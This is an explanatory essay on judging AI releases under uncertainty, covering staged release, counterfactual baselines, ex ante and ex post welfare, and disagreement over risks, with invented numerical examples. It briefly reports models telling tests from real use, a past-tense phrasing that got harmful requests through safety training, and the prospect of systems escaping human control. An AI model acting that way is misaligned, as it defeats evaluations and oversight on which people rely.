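# Judging whether to release an AI capability whose effects cannot be foreseen

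## What it means to judge a release before its effects are known

Releasing an AI capability means making it available to people outside the company that developed it, whether to a few chosen users or to everyone. The developer has to decide whether to release it, and a regulator may have to approve the release, before anyone knows how the capability will affect its users or other people. Welfare economics and decision theory both bear on how to make this decision well. The first studies how well off people are under different arrangements, and the second studies how to choose when the results are uncertain. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) combines the two in a formal model of an AI release, and several of the definitions here follow that paper.

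*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that tests before release often fail to predict how a system behaves in the world. Models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and some harms appear only once people rely on the system. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to harm.

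Developers are in much the same position. Guerreiro and colleagues quote an interview in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that some long-term risks are "probably hard to precisely imagine and model" and that the only appropriate way to address them is to "ship product and learn". On this view, releasing a product provides evidence about its effects. That is plausible for many effects, but the people who supply the evidence also suffer any harm, so the value of learning cannot by itself settle whether to release.

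### The options

A developer with a finished capability can release it to everyone, release it to some, wait, or withhold it. A limited release gives the capability to a small share of users, partly to learn its effects. Economists call this beta testing. A staged release widens access in steps, and the developer can stop or turn back depending on the results of the previous step. Waiting and withholding both keep the capability unreleased for now, but a developer who waits intends to decide again later. Waiting is useful only if new information is likely to arrive.

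The form of access matters as well as the number of users, partly because it affects whether the developer can reverse a release. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguishes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted by the developer, available through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. A company that runs a model on its own servers can shut off access quickly. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a company cannot effectively take back a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, once it has published them.

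Regulators choose from a similar list, and the United States government used much of it in June 2026. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a directive that blocked their use by foreign nationals. Two weeks later, the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the administration could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, puts their number at about 20. An executive order earlier that month had also created a voluntary framework for developers, under which officials could vet the most advanced models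 for up to 30 days before public release.

Withholding a model can have harms and benefits of its own. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* relays a report by the news outlet Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic hold unreleased models far more capable than their public ones, and that researchers have not found reliable ways to control how these models behave in internal tests. Anthropic commented that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe.

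### What would happen otherwise

The effect of each of these options depends on what it is compared with. The effect of a release is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. What would have happened without it is called the counterfactual, and much of the disagreement about particular releases is about this.

The usual method for estimating harms starts from a baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical frequencies and expert judgment to estimate the risk of, say, a type of cyberattack when attackers have no language model, then estimates how much the model adds, which is the marginal risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The method is harder to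 apply to harms that only AI could cause, such as a system escaping human control, because they have no historical frequency to use as a baseline.

Benefits need the same treatment, though they get it less often. In November 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown high-severity vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Because OpenAI made those discoveries with its own staff, they are a benefit of building the model, not of releasing it. An argument for release has to rest on what outside customers can do in addition.

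Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that developers judge a new model against different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model, or competitors' models. The same model can look dangerous or harmless depending on the baseline. It makes sense to compare a model with what is already available because, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues, a model that only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities adds very little risk. The Chinese developer DeepSeek based its December 2026 release policy on comparisons of this kind. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company may release a model that falls below the strongest existing open-weight model in a given area of risk. A model that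 matches or exceeds that reference needs further analysis, mitigation and approval, and in the highest tier DeepSeek will not publish weights without documented evidence of a safety margin.

Each release can raise the baseline against which the next is judged. Suppose the yearly chance of some serious attack is 1% without AI, and each of ten successive models raises it by half a percentage point. Every developer can truthfully report that its model adds only half a point, yet after the tenth the chance is 6%. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. A related problem arises if each company counts its competitors' expected systems as part of the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each may then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

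Some of this difficulty goes away once it is clear who is deciding. A single developer cannot control its rivals, so it should judge the effects of its own choice against what they will actually do. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) takes this approach in a welfare model where other actors eventually acquire the capability anyway, so withholding only delays it. A regulator with authority over all the developers should not take their releases as given, because it is deciding on those releases too. However, neither the developer nor the regulator can finish the comparison on the day of release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that a baseline comparison at release does not settle how much harm will follow, because users may later modify an open-weight model or remove its safeguards.

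### Welfare and the moment of judgement

Welfare means how well off people are, counting everyone the release affects, whether they are users, non-users or the developer. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, a household that buys access gains the value of using the AI, minus the price and any harm the AI does to that household. Every household, whether or not it buys access, also loses from harms caused by other people's use. Social welfare is the total for all households and the developer. The price cancels out of this total because each dollar a user pays goes to the developer, which leaves the benefit of use minus all harms.

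Economists imagine a planner who wants the best result for society as a whole and would therefore choose the option with the highest sum. This requires the strong assumption that harms and benefits can be measured on one scale. It also leaves who gains and who loses to be addressed through separate transfers of money, which governments may or may not make. Ziosi and colleagues observe that cost-benefit analysis works poorly under high uncertainty and for harms that are hard to quantify, both of which are common with advanced AI. The sum is still useful for keeping track of effects, because anyone who uses it to favour or oppose a release has to say which ones they are counting.

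Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, showed that whether an arrangement counts as efficient depends on when one evaluates people's welfare. A release can be evaluated at three stages. Before release, the planner can only use ex ante welfare, which is how well off people can expect to be given the beliefs held at that point. After a trial or some months of use, at what economists call the interim stage, evidence has changed those beliefs, but the long-run effects are still uncertain, so the planner forms a new expectation. Once the effects have played out, the planner can use ex post welfare, which is how well off people turned out to be.

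Guerreiro and colleagues model the same sequence. In the first period, the developer chooses between a full release and a test on some users. In the second, it sees what the test revealed, if anything, and decides whether to release or withdraw. The true size of the harm becomes known only after that decision. A release can look good in the first period and bad in the second even if nobody made a mistake.

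### Risk, ambiguity and unawareness

Besides its everyday sense of any chance of harm, "risk" has a narrower meaning in decision theory: a situation in which the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Some effects of AI come close to this. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or offering unsafe medical advice. With measurements like these, a developer can estimate how many bad answers a warmer chatbot will give and weigh them against any benefit to users from the warmth.

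Under ambiguity, the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies knew what outcome they feared, but nobody could say with any precision how likely it was. A planner in that position has a range of possible expected values, whereas the developer of the warm chatbot has something close to a single figure. One response, called robust decision making, is to check how each option performs across many plausible futures, though Ziosi and colleagues regard its suitability for frontier AI as largely untested.

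Unawareness goes further: the decision-maker does not have the possibility in mind at all. Examples are awkward to give, because anyone who can name one is no longer unaware of it, so they have to come from the past. Researchers discovered that putting a harmful request into the past tense could get it through a model's safety training. A developer to whom this had never occurred would not have thought it improbable. It would simply have been missing from the list of things to test, and no amount of care with the probabilities of the listed items would have brought it in. (Formal theories of unawareness have to represent this gap somehow, which is a good deal harder than representing a low probability.)

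People can still suspect that their list is incomplete. When OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol, it said that the model did not cross the company's risk threshold but acknowledged that unforeseen risks were possible, especially in combination with other tools. AP (2026) reports that the company gave this uncertainty as one of its reasons for a phased release.

### Harm to others and harm to oneself

An externality is an effect of one person's use on other people that the user does not pay for. AI-assisted fraud is an obvious example, and Guerreiro and colleagues add political polarisation and threats to financial stability. In their model, the external harm to each household grows in proportion to the number of users, and a household cannot avoid it by not buying the AI.

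*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) gives a simple formula for such an effect. An attacker who takes over an AI agent inside a firm may also harm the firm's customers and partners. Let *p* be the probability of a breach, *L* the loss to the firm, and *e* the damage to outsiders as a proportion of *L*. The expected loss to society is then (1 + *e*)*pL*. If *e* is 0.5, society loses 1.5 times as much as the firm does. The firm considers only *pL*, and the paper concludes that it will deploy either as much AI as is best for society or more.

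An internality is a harm to the user that the user doesn't consider when choosing. Guerreiro and colleagues focus on AI systems that manipulate people or exploit their cognitive biases, leading them to make choices that lower their own welfare. Someone who expects a chatbot to waste some of their time will pay less for it, so the price reflects that harm. But when users overlook a harm, their willingness to pay overstates the product's benefit to them, and strong sales are weaker evidence that it is good for them.

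### A numerical example

The following case and its numbers are invented. The numbers are small enough to follow by hand, and later comparisons use the same case.

Full release of a capability gives a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. The capability has a 0.2 probability of being harmful, in which case it also causes harm of 45 in each period in which people use it. The harm may fall on users or on others, since welfare counts both. Withholding gives 0, assuming that nobody else would release anything similar and that the capability does no harm while it stays with the developer.

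If the capability is harmless, a period of full release is worth 10. If it is harmful, the period is worth 10 − 45 = −35. Expected welfare per period is therefore

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−35) = 8 − 7 = +1.

Now let the probability of harm be 0.3 and leave everything else alone:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−35) = 7 − 10.5 = −3.5.

A planner who had to choose once, between full release and none, would release in the first case and withhold in the second. Developers and regulators usually have more options. Whether they should release at once, start with a few users or wait depends on whether they can undo the release if the capability proves harmful, and on whether evidence of harm can emerge while everyone waits or only through use.

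## Welfare judged before the outcome and after it

The invented example gave each outcome a single welfare total, +10 for a period when the capability is harmless and −35 for one when it does harm. These totals omit who gains and who loses. Two planners who agree on every probability and effect can still rank releases differently, because one may look at what each person can expect while the other looks at how well-being will be distributed once the outcome is known.

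### The two formulas

Economists call each complete way that things could turn out a state. Let *pₛ* be the probability of state *s*, and let *uᵢₛ* be the well-being, or utility, of person *i* in that state. Ex ante welfare adds up each person's expected utility:

Ex ante welfare = Σᵢ ( Σₛ *pₛ uᵢₛ* ).

The inner sum is what person *i* can expect, and the outer sum runs over everybody. A planner who uses the ex post formula works in the other order, first judging the whole distribution of well-being in each state with some function *W* and then taking the expectation:

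Expected ex post welfare = Σₛ *pₛ W*(*u₁ₛ*, …, *uₙₛ*).

Despite its name, this second formula is also for use before the outcome is known. It has nothing to do with hindsight.

For a utilitarian, *W* is the plain sum of everyone's well-being, so the two formulas add the same numbers in a different order. Suppose the ten users in the invented case share the benefit and any harm equally. Each gains 1 for certain and loses 4.5 with probability 0.2, so the expected gain is 0.1 per user and 1 for all ten, the same total as working outcome by outcome.

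The two results match because everyone uses the same probabilities and the utilitarian only adds up utilities. Egalitarians also apply an aversion to inequality, some to people's expected utilities and others to the well-being people end up with. Hayashi and Lombardi (2018), in *Fair social decision under uncertainty and belief disagreements*, note that a planner who requires both orders of calculation to give the same answer has to be a utilitarian.

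### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for simply adding utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi (1955), who derived a weighted sum of utilities from premises that look modest in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out these premises as follows.

The first premise is that each person ranks lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with their probabilities, in line with the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, the person can compare any two lotteries, does so consistently and without sudden jumps, and does not reverse a ranking when both lotteries are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Anyone who meets these axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility.

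The second premise is that the planner's ranking of lotteries for society meets the same axioms. The third is the Pareto principle. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner. If at least one person prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the planner prefers the first.

From these premises it follows that the planner values any lottery *L* at

*W*(*L*) = *a₁U₁*(*L*) + … + *aₙUₙ*(*L*) + *b*,

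where *Uᵢ*(*L*) is person *i*'s expected utility and every weight *aᵢ* is positive. The core of the proof is short. By the Pareto principle, the planner's value for a lottery can depend only on the individuals' expected utilities. A half-and-half mixture of two lotteries gives each person the average of the two expected utilities, and the second premise requires the planner's value to be the average too. Only a weighted sum plus a constant behaves this way for every mixture.

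Harsanyi's theorem also has an unstated premise that everyone holds the same beliefs. Mongin and Pivato (2019) point out in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty* that this follows from making the probabilities part of the description of each lottery. The theorem generally fails when people's beliefs differ as well as their interests.

Even with shared beliefs, the theorem supports less than Harsanyi wanted. It does not make the weights equal, and the economist Amartya Sen objected that its utilities describe choices under risk and need not measure well-being. If someone prefers a coin flip between $1,000 and nothing to a certain $500, then *U*(1000) − *U*(500) is greater than *U*(500) − *U*(0). This reflects a taste for risk and does not show that the second $500 would do the person more good than the first. A planner weighing a user's convenience against a bystander's safety therefore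 still needs a separate measure of well-being.

The theorem is most useful for showing what egalitarians must give up. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, explains that ex ante egalitarians keep the Pareto principle by dropping the requirement that the planner maximise expected social welfare, whereas ex post egalitarians keep that requirement and drop at least part of the Pareto principle.

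### Independent losses and common losses

Suppose two releases each have 1,000 users, and each user has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a loss that takes their well-being from 100 to 0. In the first release, the losses are independent. In the second, either all the users suffer the loss or none do. The expected number of users who suffer the loss is one in both releases.

The likely outcomes differ greatly, though. With independent losses, there is a 63% chance that at least one user loses, but only about a one in ten million chance that ten or more do. With common losses, there is a 99.9% chance that nobody loses and a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 users do.

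A utilitarian ranks the two releases equally, because each has an expected total loss of 100. An ex ante egalitarian does too, because every user has an expected well-being of 99.9 in both. So do many ex post egalitarians. A common ex post method gives extra weight to the worst-off by, say, taking the square root of each person's well-being before adding. The expected value of that sum depends only on each person's own chances, so it makes no difference whether the losses happen together.

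Fleurbaey's own criterion does distinguish the two releases. For each outcome he asks what level of well-being, if everyone had it, would be just as good as the actual distribution, and then takes the expectation of that level. With the square root as the measure of inequality aversion, one finds the level by averaging the square roots of everyone's well-being and squaring the result. When one user in 1,000 has 0 and the rest have 100, the level is 99.8, which is 0.1 below average well-being because of the inequality. When all 1,000 lose together, everyone is equal, so the level is the same as average well-being. The expected level is 99.8 for the independent losses and 99.9 for the common ones, so Fleurbaey's egalitarian prefers the release in which everyone loses together.

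Someone averse to catastrophe has the opposite ranking and prefers independent losses to common ones. If they measure the badness of an outcome by the square of the number of people who lose, the expected badness is about 2 for independent losses and 1,000 for common ones.

Common losses matter for AI because many people use the same model. All users of a hosted model may depend on one set of weights, and an update can reach them all at once. Products from different companies may also run on the same model, so spreading users over several products may not make their risks independent. However, people use a model for different things, so a flaw will rarely hurt every user. In a more realistic case, there is a 1% chance that the model has a serious flaw, and if it does, each user has a 1-in-10 chance of running into it. The risk per user is still 1 in 1,000.

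| | Independent losses | Possible shared flaw | All lose together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of losers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that anyone loses | 63% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Fleurbaey's expected level, with square roots | 99.80 | 99.81 | 99.90 |
| Expected square of the number of losers | 2 | 101 | 1,000 |

The catastrophe-averse judge considers the possible shared flaw about 50 times as bad as independent losses, while Fleurbaey's egalitarian considers the two almost equally bad. This is because a flaw that hurts 100 users and spares 900 still creates a lot of inequality. If a developer reports only the risk per user, neither of them has enough information to judge the release.

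Fleurbaey defends preferring the release that could hurt everyone, starting from cases in which all people share the same fate in every state. Suppose the common-loss release also gives each user a guaranteed benefit of 0.2. The expected loss is 0.1, so every user gains in expectation, and all users fare equally in every outcome. A planner who refuses this release out of aversion to catastrophe overrules all the users without protecting any of them from inequality. Fleurbaey thinks people favour avoiding catastrophe mainly because they imagine a disaster that also endangers later generations, in which case the calculation should include those generations.

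This is a good argument, but it assumes that the figures include every effect of a mass loss. If 1,000 firms lose their data on the same day, they may compete for the few specialists who can restore it. If this makes each loss 20% worse, the expected loss rises from 100 to 120, and a utilitarian too prefers independent losses. So a planner can have good reason to fear common losses without any special aversion to catastrophe, provided the knock-on harms are real and the estimate includes them.

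### Diamond's objection

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond challenged Harsanyi's second premise, that a planner should maximise expected utility for society. Suppose a planner must give an indivisible prize to Ann or Bob, who have equal claims to it. The prize is worth 4 units of utility to whoever gets it. The planner can give it to Ann or flip a coin. Total utility is 4 either way, so a utilitarian is indifferent. Diamond thought the coin was better because it gives Bob a fair chance.

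This preference conflicts with the axioms. A planner who treats Ann and Bob alike is indifferent between giving the prize to Ann and giving it to Bob. Under expected utility, a coin flip between two equally good options is as good as either of them, so the planner cannot strictly prefer the flip. The objection also applies to ex post egalitarians, since one person ends up with 4 and the other with 0 whatever the planner does.

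Harsanyi answered in 1975 that planners should meet the ordinary standards of rationality. Sen replied that this begs the question, since the example is meant to test those standards. Harsanyi also argued that Ann and Bob have already been through the "great lottery of life", in which each might have been born as the other. Someone who did not know which of them they would be would have the same chance of the prize under either option, so the coin adds nothing. This argument depends on treating uncertainty about who one is like any other uncertainty. Mongin and Pivato cite later work in which Simon Grant and colleagues reject that step.

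Fleurbaey, following the philosopher John Broome, replies instead that if a fair chance matters, losing after a fair draw is a different outcome from losing without one. Bob's utility should be higher when he loses after a fair draw, and if the planner counts this difference, she can prefer the coin and still maximise expected utility. She doesn't have to give up the axioms, but she still has to decide how much a fair chance is worth.

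The same issue can arise when a developer has room for 1,000 users in a trial and 50,000 equally suitable people apply. Choosing by lottery and choosing the first 1,000 in alphabetical order may produce the same total benefit. Anyone who thinks the lottery is fairer has to include that fairness in the assessment, because the total benefit does not reflect it.

### Why judge the outcomes?

A planner who agrees with Diamond has a further problem after the coin has landed. If the coin favours Ann, the planner faces the original choice again, between giving her the prize and flipping a coin, and the reason for flipping still seems to apply. The economist Peter Hammond was among those who raised this difficulty. He based his case for ex post evaluation on dynamic consistency, the requirement that a plan made in advance should still look right when the time comes to carry it out.

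The difficulty also arises in an example from Mongin and Pivato's survey, which can be read as a choice about whether to compensate the losers from a release. The example has two people and two equally likely states. Without compensation, one person ends up with a well-being of 81 and the other with 9, and the state determines which is which. With compensation, they end up with 64 and 25. Compensation lowers the total from 90 to 89, so each person's expected well-being falls from 45 to 44.5.

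Before the outcome, both people prefer to do without compensation, and an ex ante egalitarian agrees, since their expectations are equal and higher that way. Once the same planner learns the state, the planner wants compensation, whichever state it is, because the sum of square roots is 9 + 3 = 12 without compensation and 8 + 5 = 13 with it. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal, who defend the ex ante approach, answer that a planner can be consistent by remembering that both people had an equal chance, so there is no need to start again. That works as a rule for sticking to plans, but it does not explain why a planner who dislikes unequal results should choose a plan that is certain to produce the more unequal one.

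Fleurbaey supports this point by imagining an adviser who knows the true state and shares the planner's values. The adviser would recommend compensation in every possible state. The planner can work this out without knowing the true state, and so should follow the recommendation at once.

The obvious objection is that both people preferred to go without. Fleurbaey replies that they did so only because neither knew who would lose. The planner does not know this either, but does know the final distribution, and an impartial judgement does not depend on who ends up in which position. Hammond (1981), in *Ex-ante and ex-post welfare optimality under uncertainty*, had already warned that people's mistakes about probabilities weaken the case for respecting their preferences over risks. Fleurbaey's argument applies even when everyone has the probabilities right.

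Some will still think that people have a right to take such gambles and should live with the results. Fleurbaey answers that people may be responsible for how much risk they accept, but not for their luck. This answer seems more convincing for a release that changes everybody's prospects than for a product people buy with a clear understanding of the odds.

Fleurbaey's criterion also has a practical drawback. A planner who uses it cannot assess the users of a capability separately from everyone else, because the well-being of people whom the release does not touch affects how much inequality it creates. A planner could avoid this problem by always respecting the wishes of a group that shares a risk equally while everyone else is unaffected. But Fleurbaey proves that a planner who does this, and who never prefers an option that is worse in every state, must be essentially a utilitarian. Fleurbaey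 calls this a serious challenge to inequality aversion in general, not only to the ex post kind.

The formula can also change how much precaution a planner takes. Adler and Treich (2016), in *Consumption, Risk and Prioritarianism*, studied how much to consume now when the future is risky and the worse-off get priority. Under standard assumptions, a planner who applies that priority to people's expected well-being consumes more now than a utilitarian would, and so provides less for the risky future. Applying it to final outcomes usually leads the planner to consume less now than a utilitarian would. A developer or regulator who cites fairness as a reason for caution therefore needs to say whether they mean fairness in expected well-being or in final outcomes.

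For AI releases, the ex post formula has the stronger case when the planner can predict how unequal the results will be but not who will lose. If a capability is almost certain to put one of two occupations out of work, the fact that both face equal odds does little to justify releasing it. When everyone affected shares the same risk and understands it, there is much less reason to set aside the gains they expect.

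### Reviewing a release after the event

Judging an outcome is different from judging the decision that led to it. In the invented example, full release was better than withholding at a 0.2 probability of harm and worse at 0.3. One release in five at 0.2 will still end at −35, while 70% of releases at 0.3 will cause no harm. A reviewer who looks only at results would blame many careful developers and praise many careless ones.

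A bad result is still some evidence about the decision. Suppose half of all developers are careful and release only when the probability of harm is 0.2, and the other half are careless and release when it is 0.5. After a harmful release, the probability that the developer was careless is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.10), or about 71%. That is enough to justify an investigation but not a verdict, since about 29% of harmful releases come from careful developers.

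Investigators have to overcome hindsight bias, the tendency to exaggerate how foreseeable an outcome was once it is known. A warning that now looks decisive may have been one of hundreds, most of which came to nothing. It helps if, before the release, the developer wrote down its estimates, evidence and the options it rejected. Investigators can then ask whether the estimates were reasonable given that evidence, and whether a smaller release or a stronger safeguard was available.

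The reviewer also has to ask what the developer could have found out, because otherwise a developer could escape blame by not looking. Suppose a test could have shown for certain whether the capability was harmful. With a 0.2 probability of harm, the developer would have released only in the harmless cases, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8 instead of 1, a gain of 7. Skipping the test was a mistake if running it would have lost less than 7 in value, counting any delay, and reasonable if it would have lost more, regardless of how the release turned out.

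Real tests miss things. If this one catches only half of harmful capabilities and never raises a false alarm, releasing after a pass has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × (−35) = 4.5, and the test is worth only 3.5. The reviewer should use the accuracy that people could reasonably have expected from the test at the time, not the accuracy it turned out to have. The relevant cost and benefit are also those to society. A developer that pays for the test while other people suffer the harm may find it cheaper not to know. (If nobody had thought of the harm at all, the reviewer has to ask instead whether a reasonable search would have brought it to mind.)

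Whether the people harmed could have known about the risk also matters. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished the luck of deliberate gambles from other luck. *Egalitarianism, option luck* quotes the definition of such a gamble as a risk someone "should have anticipated and might have declined". A user who read a clear warning may fit this description, but a bystander harmed by someone else's use does not, and neither does a user whom the developer never told about the risk.

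Deciding when a release is ready for review can be hard. Mongin and Pivato describe an objection by Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse that what counts as a final outcome in one description is an uncertain prospect in a more detailed one. For example, a loss of skill measured among users a year after a release may be temporary or permanent. A reviewer therefore has to choose a date and say which effects are still uncertain.

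Once people know that the capability in the example is harmful, each further period of use reduces welfare by 35, so the developer should withdraw it without delay if it can, whether or not the original decision was sound. Reviews should also cover releases that went well and capabilities that developers withheld. When the probability of harm is 0.3 and the developer would otherwise withhold, the perfect test is again worth 7, because it would allow release in the 70% of cases where the capability is harmless. Skipping a cheap test is just as much a mistake in this case, but the people who would have benefited will probably never find out.

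## When developers, users and regulators disagree about the risks

Developers, users and regulators often lack the shared beliefs that Harsanyi's theorem requires. A company may consider a harm unlikely while its regulator considers it quite probable, and two groups of users may each expect to do better than the other. They may still all support a release, but their agreement does not by itself show that the release raises welfare.

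### Unanimous support

The ex ante Pareto principle supports that conclusion. It extends Harsanyi's third premise, that the planner should follow unanimous preferences, to people who each judge by their own beliefs. The principle seems hard to dispute, since a planner who rejects it may have to refuse people something they all want.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the best-known counterexample, a duel. Two gentlemen can fight or back down. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Fighting is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above five in six (about 83%). Each man is at least 85% sure he will win, so both prefer to fight. They cannot both be right, and if they had similar beliefs, at least one would back down.

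In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. People agree on a choice only because their conflicting beliefs happen to offset their conflicting interests. Mongin argues that a planner needs reasons for a choice and has to take them from the people concerned. If those reasons contradict each other, the agreement gives the planner no reason to follow it. This doesn't show that the choice is bad. Gilboa and colleagues likewise do not argue that duels should never take place, only that society cannot justify one by pointing out that both men want it.

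Mongin's own example is a bridge between a poor country and its fast-growing neighbour. Some of the poor country's people want the bridge because they expect it to end a way of life they dislike. The rest want it because they love that way of life and expect the bridge to leave it unchanged. An AI release could likewise draw support both from people who hope it will transform their profession and from people who are confident it won't.

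A case with numbers makes the problem easier to see. Suppose two rival groups of firms compete for the same contracts, and a developer could release a tool that will help one group win business from the other. Nobody knows yet which group it will suit. Business worth 12.5 will move from the losing group to the winning one, and each group will spend 2.5 on using the tool, so the winners gain 10 and the losers lose 15. Nobody else gains or loses. Each group is 80% sure that it will win, and therefore expects

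0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = +5.

Both groups support the release, and their expected gains add up to +10. But whichever group wins, it gains 10 and the other loses 15, for a total of −5.

### Mongin's impossibility result

Mongin proved in 1995 that the conflict is general. His theorem concerns a group of people and a planner who all maximise expected utility. The people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, and the planner follows the ex ante Pareto principle. If the principle requires the planner to follow only unanimous strict preferences, the planner must copy either one person's probabilities or one person's utilities, which Mongin calls a form of dictatorship. If the principle takes Harsanyi's full form, which also covers indifference, no such planner can exist.

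The two groups of firms show why. Suppose the planner adds up their expected gains, using each group's own probabilities, and gives the first group's welfare a weight of *a* and the second's a weight of *b*. If the first group wins, its welfare has a weight of 0.8*a* and the second group's has a weight of 0.2*b*, a ratio of 4*a*/*b*. If the second group wins, the ratio is *a*/(4*b*). A planner with one set of probabilities and fixed views about whose welfare matters would have the same ratio in both outcomes. Here the ratios can match only if the planner ignores one of the groups.

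Some economists accept this and keep the full Pareto principle. Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, attribute this position to Darrell Duffie and Yves Sprumont, and note that under it society's decisions no longer maximise expected utility. Mongin and Pivato develop a version in which the weights depend on the outcome, so that people count for more if they thought the actual outcome likely. They suggest that this could reward good predictors, but also that bad predictors may deserve compensation, or that the accuracy of people's beliefs should not affect how much their welfare counts. The last view seems right for AI releases, because guessing correctly which firms a tool would favour does not entitle a group to more consideration than its rivals.

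Most of the literature weakens the Pareto principle instead. Gilboa and colleagues apply it only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of each option's outcomes, which excludes the duel and the tool. They prove that a planner who follows this restricted principle must use a weighted combination of people's utilities and, more surprisingly, of their probabilities.

### Two tests for spurious agreement

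People rarely agree on every probability, so their support would rarely count if it depended on such agreement. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) therefore proposes a more permissive test. One option passes against another if everyone it affects prefers it given their own beliefs, and if there is a single set of probabilities under which they would all gain, even if nobody believes those probabilities.

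Let *q* be the probability that the first group of firms wins. The first group gains in expectation if 10*q* − 15(1 − *q*) > 0, so *q* must be above 0.6. The second group gains in expectation if 10(1 − *q*) − 15*q* > 0, so *q* must be below 0.4. No value of *q* meets both conditions, so the tool fails.

Disagreement alone doesn't cause a failure. In one of the paper's examples, a computer scientist is 90% sure that her start-up will succeed, while an investor puts its chances at 30%. The investor supplies $1 million in return for half of a $10 million profit. At 30%, the investor's expected gain is 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million, and the founder's is also positive because she risks none of her own money. The deal therefore makes sense under either person's beliefs.

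A regulator could find this test convenient because it requires knowing only what each party would gain or lose in each outcome, not what anyone really believes. A company therefore cannot pass by exaggerating its confidence, though the gains and losses are themselves hard to estimate. However, failing the test does not make withholding the tool the better option. Both groups of firms still want it, and failure means only that their agreement can't be used as an argument for releasing it.

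*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) starts with a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about whether a pillow had a natural or an artificial filling. Each was 90% sure he was right. The loser would pay the winner $100, but they had to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner would pay $50 to replace it. Each therefore expected to gain 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $100 = $35, even though together they were certain to lose the $50 spent on a new pillow.

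To apply the belief-neutral criterion, the planner calculates expected total welfare under every reasonable belief, which normally means every weighted average of the beliefs people hold. One option is worse than another if its total is lower under all of these beliefs. The tool for the two groups of firms has a total of −5 under any belief, so withholding it is better by this criterion.

Adding up a total requires deciding how much each group's welfare counts, but a second version of the criterion does not. By the first group's beliefs, the tool has an expected value of +5 for the first group and 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 15 = −10 for the second. If the second group paid the first 7 and nobody used the tool, both would be better off by those beliefs. A suitable payment exists for every other reasonable belief too, so the tool is wasteful no matter whose welfare the planner favours. Brunnermeier and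 colleagues describe this as an externality, because each side expects its own gain to be smaller than the other's loss, although one of the three disagrees with that use of the word.

### Using the planner's own beliefs

A planner could also calculate expected welfare using only the planner's own probabilities. This is simpler and always produces a ranking. For the tool, the result is again −5.

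The three methods differ more in the earlier invented case, which had a benefit of 10 and a possible harm of 45. If the probability of harm is *p*, expected welfare is 10 − 45*p*, which is positive when *p* is below about 22%. Suppose two groups share the benefit and any harm equally but disagree about *p*, which the planner puts at 25%.

| Beliefs | No-betting test | Belief-neutral criterion | Planner's own belief |
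|---|---|---|---|
| Rival groups are each 80% sure of winning | Does not support release | Withhold | Withhold |
| Groups put harm at 5% and 20% | Release | Release | Withhold |
| Groups put harm at 10% and 30% | No ranking | No ranking | Withhold |

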